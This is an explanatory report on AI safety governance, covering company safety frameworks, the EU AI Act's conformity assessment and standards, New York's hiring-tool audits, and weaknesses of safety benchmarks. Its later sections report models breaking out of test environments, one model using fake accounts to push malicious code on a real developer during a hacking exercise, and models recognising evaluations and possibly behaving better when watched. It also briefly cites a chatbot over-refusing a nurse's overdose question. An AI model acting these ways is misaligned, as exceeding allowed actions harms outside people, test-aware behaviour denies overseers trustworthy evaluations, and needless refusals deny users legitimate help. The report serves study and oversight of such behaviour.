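Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed such policies in 2023 and keeps a list of them. Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the number of signatories to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that 12 of them had published a framework. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had published nothing that METR counted.

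Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published the first versions of their safety policies before the Seoul summit, so the promise can't have prompted those three. The deadline may have prompted some of the rest. All 12 policies were public by the March 2025 edition of METR's report comparing them, and no other company had published one by the December edition. The companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

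### What the frameworks contain

The December edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists which of the 12 policies include each element.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
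| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company allowed for changes to its policy, but a third set no conditions for halting development. Only six policies have capability thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A policy without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the Seoul promise, because companies could define their thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk.

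The wording of a safety policy matters as much as which elements it includes. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which would make them optional under the internet engineers' definition of MAY. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so help that an attacker could get elsewhere may not count. OpenAI says it won't release a model with dangerous abilities until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risk, but OpenAI itself judges whether the reduction is sufficient.

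The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported in February 2025 that most of the original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the Seoul promise. A test that requires every part groups very different companies together, as the full WCAG test does with websites. Mistral had no framework, while Meta had one with thresholds and halting conditions.

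In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an index in which outside experts graded seven developers on safety. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. The grades depend on the experts' views of what a developer should do, which can go well beyond what the developer has promised.

Neither kind of review can establish whether a company obeys its own thresholds. The company usually runs the decisive tests and judges the results, so outsiders learn that a threshold was crossed only if the company reports it. California has made some of these promises legally binding. Under Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, large developers must publish a framework and "comply with" it, though they still write the framework themselves.

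### Late reports and changed rules

Outsiders can see some departures because release dates and policy documents are public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety information about three weeks later. A Google product manager said that the first release was experimental and that the company had already tested the model's safety. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

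OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its major models. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need a separate report. "Frontier" roughly means the most capable models available, but in practice each developer decides which of its models qualify.

These cases are hard to call clear breaches because, under the Seoul text, companies should be transparent about how they carry out their promises but have no deadline for reporting on each model. The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before anyone outside Google could read its safety test results. A deadline tied to the release would have been easy to write and check.

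Anthropic has changed its voluntary safety policy more than once. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for the model so that it no longer had to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders, such as employees who worked on the systems that handle them. In February 2026, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued.

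That argument may be right, but the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks can't be kept within limits has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that the same text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. A promise that a company can rewrite gives weak protection once it becomes hard to keep, but publishing each version lets outsiders see what changed. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy after 3.0. METR's table of common elements is based on version 2.2, so it is out of date for Anthropic.

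### Can outsiders check the marks on AI images?

Outsiders can test the promise to mark AI-generated images without the developer's help. They can make an image, download it and look for three kinds of mark:

- **A visible label**, which anyone can see and often crop out.
- **Metadata**, a record attached to the file that names the tool that made it. Many companies use Content Credentials, a format from an industry group called C2PA. A screenshot doesn't carry the record over.
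- **A hidden watermark**, a pattern in the image itself. It can survive some editing, but people need the right detector to find it.

Wang and colleagues arrived at the 92% score for this commitment by scoring documents, not by running such a test. Half of the companies passed because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged about 84%. Six of those eight sit on C2PA's steering committee, and Apple was the only company to score zero.

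The results from tests of real products are less favourable. In a 2025 study, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image systems and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because many of the systems come from companies that never signed the White House commitments. The study therefore measures industry practice more than whether signatories kept their commitments.

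A mark can also disappear after the content leaves the developer. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried Content Credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. One video is a small test, but it shows the same weakness as cookie consent, where a correct record doesn't help if the next company ignores it. The 2023 commitment covered creating the mark and working with others on a shared technical framework, but it did not oblige social platforms to show the mark.

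### The 2026 White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored well in Wang and colleagues' study, did not sign the accord.

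The two-page Accord says that companies should set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
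3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone acts on the findings.

The wording on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had got beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

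The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House statement says the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

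The three sets of promises differ most in who checks them.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 20 by 2025 | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models, protect weights, report publicly, mark AI content | Set risk limits and stop if a model exceeds them | Build controls and have others check them |
| Fixed dates | None | Framework by February 2025 | Five steps by the end of January 2027 |
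| Outside checks | Experts test models, but nobody reviews the commitments | Companies explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | Each company hires an auditor |
| What the public sees | Reports on models | The framework and how the company applies it, with exceptions | A timetable for controls |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The Accord's important improvement over its predecessors is that an auditor inside the company can see the controls that Wang and colleagues could only look for in published documents. In 2024, such an auditor could have examined weight security and found out what the zeros meant. The dates also make it possible to tell within weeks whether a company has taken the first steps.

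In other ways the Accord requires less. In Mascellino's account, none of its four layers requires companies to report to the public, reward outsiders who find flaws, or mark AI-generated content. The layers also include nothing like the Seoul promise to stop if a company can't control the risks. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the dates is for publishing an audit, so outsiders may learn that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found.

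Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are due to be in place a month before the companies must have minimum standards for their controls, so at first they may have no settled standard to audit against. Each company will set its own standards unless the signatories agree on common ones at the regular meetings promised in the Accord. The companies will also choose and hire their own auditors, which is the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

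Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law. Until then, a company could hire a lenient auditor, or none, without breaking any new rule.

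## What does conformity assessment of AI systems check?

Under the EU's AI Act, conformity assessment mostly checks a provider's documents and working methods, and the provider usually does the checking. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under their own name. The Act is binding, unlike AI developers' promises to governments, but its duties for "high-risk" systems don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how many providers meet them. Researchers have measured what employers did in New York City, which has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

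### From legal requirements to the CE mark

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside check, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it is a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control.

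A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants would go through these steps:

1. **Classify the system.** Hiring is on the list. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people, as this one does.
2. **Meet the requirements.** Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products.
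3. **Apply harmonised standards, if they exist.** This is optional, but a firm that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gains a presumption of conformity.
4. **Assess conformity.** The firm does this itself or hires a notified body, the kind of independent assessor that approved PIP's breast implants.
5. **Declare and mark.** The firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.
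6. **Monitor the system in use.** The firm reports serious incidents and repeats the assessment after any substantial change. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documents, test the system and order it off the market.

The requirements contain few numbers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a provider needs a way to show whether 85%, for example, is enough. Standards are supposed to help with this. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that the presumption of conformity lets a provider point to a shared method instead of defending its own line by line.

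A provider that assesses itself uses a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. The documentation must include test results, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests.

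A notified body, which the provider chooses and pays, examines the same material. It can also see the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's evidence doesn't satisfy it.

### Who may assess their own system?

Most providers of systems on the Annex III list may assess themselves.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit or education | The provider |
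| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, without such standards | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

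Missing standards therefore affect providers very differently. A hiring firm can still assess itself, though it has to work out its own evidence. The maker of a face-recognition system must go to a notified body until standards covering the requirements exist. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that governments have been slow to designate such bodies.

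### One standard so far

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed its April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*). It has counted as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The others, including those on risk management and conformity assessment, were still in development in October.

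EN 18286 covers the organisation that provides an AI system. A provider of hiring software can follow it to show that it has procedures for testing the software, but doing so creates no presumption that the software is accurate or that its training data are sound. The provider has to argue those points without a cited standard.

Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of testing AI. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a standard needs tests that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results, but the same AI model can give different answers to the same question. They propose redefining reproducibility as the stability of a measured property. A laboratory would rerun a test under controlled variations, report the spread of the results, and check that it stays within set limits.

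A general AI standard also can't set one error rate for every use. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients. Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to define the tests and separate standards for each sector to set the thresholds. This seems sensible, but even a complete set of general standards would leave providers to make many of the decisions about what is good enough until the sector standards are published.

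The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found other problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying both dates to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. Once it confirmed that these were available, providers of Annex III systems would have had six months to comply and makers of regulated products twelve. Niestadt reports that under the proposal the duties would start by 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, even if the tools were not ready.

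The final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, drops the link and fixes the start at those two latest dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026. The change gives providers certainty, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked for these fixed dates. Telecoms companies wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place, while campaign groups disputed the need for any delay.

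According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the delay was meant to ensure that standards and support measures were in place first. The US Department of Justice gave a similar reason, a lack of staff and technology, for postponing its web accessibility rule. The European case for delay is stronger in one respect, because WCAG had existed for years when the Department postponed its deadline, whereas providers of AI systems had no harmonised standard when the Omnibus passed.

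Still, the standards are optional, and a provider could have started managing risks and documenting its data without them. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. People harmed by a faulty hiring or credit system before December 2027 will have to rely on other laws, such as discrimination and data protection law.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main procedure. Makers of machines with AI will follow machinery safety rules, which the Commission must supplement to keep protection at an equivalent level.

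### Who writes the standards?

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public had a right to know who its experts worked for, because harmonised standards have legal effects and bear on fundamental rights.

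The group and the Commission even disagree about who sits on the committee. The group had counted 55% of the committee's members as coming from companies or consultancies. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group ran in March 2025. Different categories could explain part of the gap, since a self-employed consultant might count as independent in one survey and as industry in the other. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because the committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The Commission says it doesn't have this information either.

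The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Seven of its officials observe the committee. It also reviews each finished standard before citing it, and helps fund groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. Some of these groups hold influential positions. For example, the small-business group leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.

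Companies' expertise is a good reason to include them in writing standards, but a weaker reason to keep their names secret. Deciding how to measure bias, or how much testing is enough, partly involves judging who should bear the risk. The Commission argues that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, but the Commission holds that the ruling applies only to finished standards that it has cited.

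CEN and CENELEC added to the dispute in October 2025 when they decided to speed up the work. They would let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and would publish a standard after a favourable public enquiry without the usual final vote, so fewer people would have a say at the end.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

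### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Organisations can now be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The certificate confirms that an organisation has a management system for AI, meaning policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews, but it doesn't certify any AI system that the organisation makes.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show conformity with the AI Act, because the Act's requirements for accuracy, logging and oversight apply to each system separately. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not a harmonised standard. The Commission considered whether it could satisfy Article 17, which regulates the organisation rather than each system, and ruled it unsuitable because it had a different concept of risk and a different overall objective. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on the organisation's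 objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A firm could sensibly accept a risk that is small for its own objectives but serious for a job applicant it rejects.

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a certified start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. They turned the Act's text into 14 requirements and asked the developers how they would meet them. Some of the requirements matched what the developers already did. The developers prioritized requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those that mainly served outside verification as box-ticking.

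One small firm whose products weren't high-risk is not enough to show how common this attitude is. But symbolic compliance could begin this way in a well-meaning company with a genuine certificate. The attitude also affects the documents that internal control relies on.

### A trial on an emotion-recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports an assessment of software for an art installation. The software reads a viewer's face through a webcam, classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and changes the course of a film in response. The researchers rebuilt an older model, assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, then improved it and assessed it again.

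| | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities across the possible answers:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

With four emotions, the maximum entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, when each gets 25%. The rebuilt model therefore gave the four emotions nearly equal probabilities, although its top choice was right about half the time. The original documentation reported accuracy but gave no indication of this. The team found the problem only by testing the model, so an assessment that consists mainly of reading documents could miss similar problems.

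The assessment also led the researchers to improve their data. The original images were not labelled by age, sex or race, so nobody could check the model for fairness. The researchers used software to add these labels, included a third collection of photographs, and simulated poor lighting and head coverings.

They concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, but some of the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images. The old model's low confidence may partly result from its training method, which didn't push its outputs towards meaningful probabilities. The new model's higher confidence may not be an improvement either. If the 79% is an average over all predictions, the model is overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time.

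The fairness result depended on the assessors' judgement. Accuracy was almost 70% for white faces and 62% for African-American ones, a gap the researchers considered acceptable. For people aged 70 and over it was only 46%. The researchers couldn't find more training images for this group and noted that older people weren't the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that other uses would require a fix before certification. Neither the Act nor any cited standard gives a limit, so an independent assessor might have agreed with them or refused to pass the model.

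The trial covered two of the catalogue's six areas, and the researchers didn't have time for others with a similar level of risk. They say the trial couldn't establish conformity with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it is not the legal procedure. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics under the Act, so without harmonised standards a provider would need a notified body to assess the system. It is also unclear whether good results in such tests predict safe behaviour in use.

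### General-purpose models

Providers of models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had a separate set of duties since August 2025. These models need no conformity assessment, notified body or CE mark. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

These providers have a code of practice, published in July 2025, instead of standards. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. Providers in the second group commit to writing a safety framework, evaluating their models and sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. They also have to say who is responsible for managing the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation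 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties, and the AI Office focuses on checking whether it follows the code. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show another way that it meets them. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing gives no presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide. The Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

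The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers go well beyond the voluntary commitments, because the AI Office can investigate a company without its consent.

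The Omnibus extended the Office's role to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and allowed the Office to inspect them remotely or on site. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including regulated products, policing and finance, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

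New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower than the AI Act, but the city has enforced it since July 2023. It covers software that scores or selects people for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group, and divides each rate by that of the most selected group:

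impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 can satisfy it. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, J. Nathan Matias and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

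The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may use one outside the city's definition, which covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules exclude a tool whose score counts for no more than the other criteria and can't overrule them. The employer decides how much weight to give the score, and outsiders can't see that decision. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell from the absence of an audit whether the employer has complied. An employer whose audit shows a low ratio also has a reason not to publish it, since the figures could help someone suing for discrimination.

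The city has done little to find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. It found that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and when the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected 75% of the calls. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors could call these cases only "potential" for much the same reason that the 373 missing audits don't prove non-compliance.

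The EU's database should reduce this problem, because a provider that wrongly exempts its system will at least leave an entry that an authority can question. A New York employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool leaves no public record. The Commission had proposed ending registration for listed systems that providers consider too minor to be high-risk, and civil society groups objected. According to the European Parliament's summary, the adopted text instead simplifies the information that providers must register.

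## Can an AI system pass its safety tests and still be unsafe?

An AI system can pass its safety tests and still be unsafe. For example, a chatbot can refuse every harmful request in a test and then comply when a user rewords one. Similarly, a web page can pass an accessibility scanner with every image labelled "image", though that label doesn't describe what any of them show. Conformity assessment and certification rely on test results, so they are only as reliable as those results are at predicting a system's behaviour in use.

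### What a safety score measures

Many AI safety tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark named after safety, honesty or fairness may measure something else. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a study of one safety benchmark, uses the term "construct" for the property a score is meant to measure. A test has construct validity if its score measures the construct.

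A tester might send a chatbot 500 dangerous requests and count the refusals to find out whether it would help people cause harm. One chatbot might score well because it refuses any request containing an alarming word, including a nurse's question about overdoses. Another might score badly because it agrees to help, though it knows too little to give useful instructions. Both counts are accurate, but they are poor measures of how much harm each chatbot could help cause.

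*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several ways researchers check whether a test is valid. The tasks should cover the whole property being tested. Scores should agree with those from other tests of the same property, differ from those on tests of other properties, and predict how the system behaves in real use. Repeatable results are not enough, because a test can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low.

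Averaging several safety tests into one score can hide a poor result on one of them. HELM Safety, a widely read set of five benchmarks, reports a single average. A model that scores 0.9 on all five gets the same average as one that scores 1.0 on four and 0.5 on the fifth, though the second model may have a serious fault.

### Two reviews of the benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks tested ability. About half of the papers discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap*. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

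A second review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), covered only safety benchmarks, 210 in all. The researchers classified each one by hand, so they advise readers to treat the counts as approximate.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Covers only known risks, specified in advance | 170 | 81% |
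| Relies mainly or wholly on a pass rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes between levels of harm | 36 | 17% |

The 81% figure is less damning than it looks, because a standard can only require tests for risks that somebody has thought of, and those tests are useful even if they miss other risks. The 34% figure is more worrying, because if a benchmark's designers don't state what it leaves out, readers can easily take a pass to mean that a system is safe in general.

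### Safety or general ability?

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, as *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports. More capable models tend to score better on them, regardless of what their developers have done about safety. If the correlation were 0.8, differences in capability would account for 64% of the variation in safety scores (0.8²), leaving 36% for everything else.

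The link is sometimes legitimate, because a model that knows more will make fewer factual mistakes, which makes it safer in medicine. But a developer could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, and for some risks, greater ability makes a model more dangerous. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could not help anyone design a weapon, while GPT-5 might.

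One remedy is to compare results across many tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks. If scores on two honesty tests correlate less with each other than with scores on a mathematics exam, the tests are probably not measuring honesty.

### From a failure rate to harm

Even a valid failure rate doesn't measure risk, which also depends on how often people make the request and how bad the result would be. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction for the first of these:

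exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, using the shares found in a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Type of request | Refused in the test | Share of real queries | Answered per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
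| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last column follows the formula. The paper's printed values, about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, don't match its own figures. The model refuses violent requests least often, but users would receive six times as many answers about sexual content as about violence. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, but many are probably milder. It also leaves out severity, even though 11 answers about self-harm could matter more than thousands of explicit stories.

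A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu's team found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in conversations about suicide attempts. They estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times greater, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about usage, but a certificate that covered only the model would not reflect the difference in usage at all.

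### Why behaviour changes after the test

Developers train models on huge collections of internet text, which can include published benchmarks and their answers, so some models are tested on questions that were in their training data. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build safety benchmarks, lists such leakage among the reasons many public benchmarks are no longer valid. Another is saturation, where most models score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish between them. A developer can also train a model on similar questions, which improves its score without necessarily changing how it behaves outside the test.

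Prompts and tools also matter. Yu and colleagues note that scores often change with the wording of a prompt or randomly between runs. Users also rephrase a refused request, add a cover story or build up to it gradually over a long conversation, which a test of single exchanges will miss. Giving a model access to email or a company's files creates risks that don't exist when it can only write text.

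A developer can also change the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters at any time, often without users noticing. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change, but several small changes could add up to a large one.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests. They gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one example of each kind, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

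The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, but not how often they notice one unprompted or whether they then act differently. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard the remaining question is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

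Newer models behaved better in testing. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The test results fit both explanations, but better training would make the models safer in ordinary use, while recognizing the test might not.

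### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. Their engines ran software that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road the controls did much less, and the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

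Repeating the official test would never have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads with portable instruments. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen had exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the California air regulator's laboratory.

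Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but the regulator found that the repaired cars still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next diesel models.

AI developers could not be caught in quite the same way as Volkswagen. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, whereas a model might learn in training to behave well when tested without anyone intending it, and investigators would find no line of code that proves it. Deception also has no unit of measurement, while nitrogen oxides can be measured in the same unit in a laboratory and on a motorway. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and drive it, but the records of how people use an AI model belong mostly to its developer.

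### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of the most capable models don't rely on benchmarks alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. The section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, rests on eight claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general would probably have been noticed. The section also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

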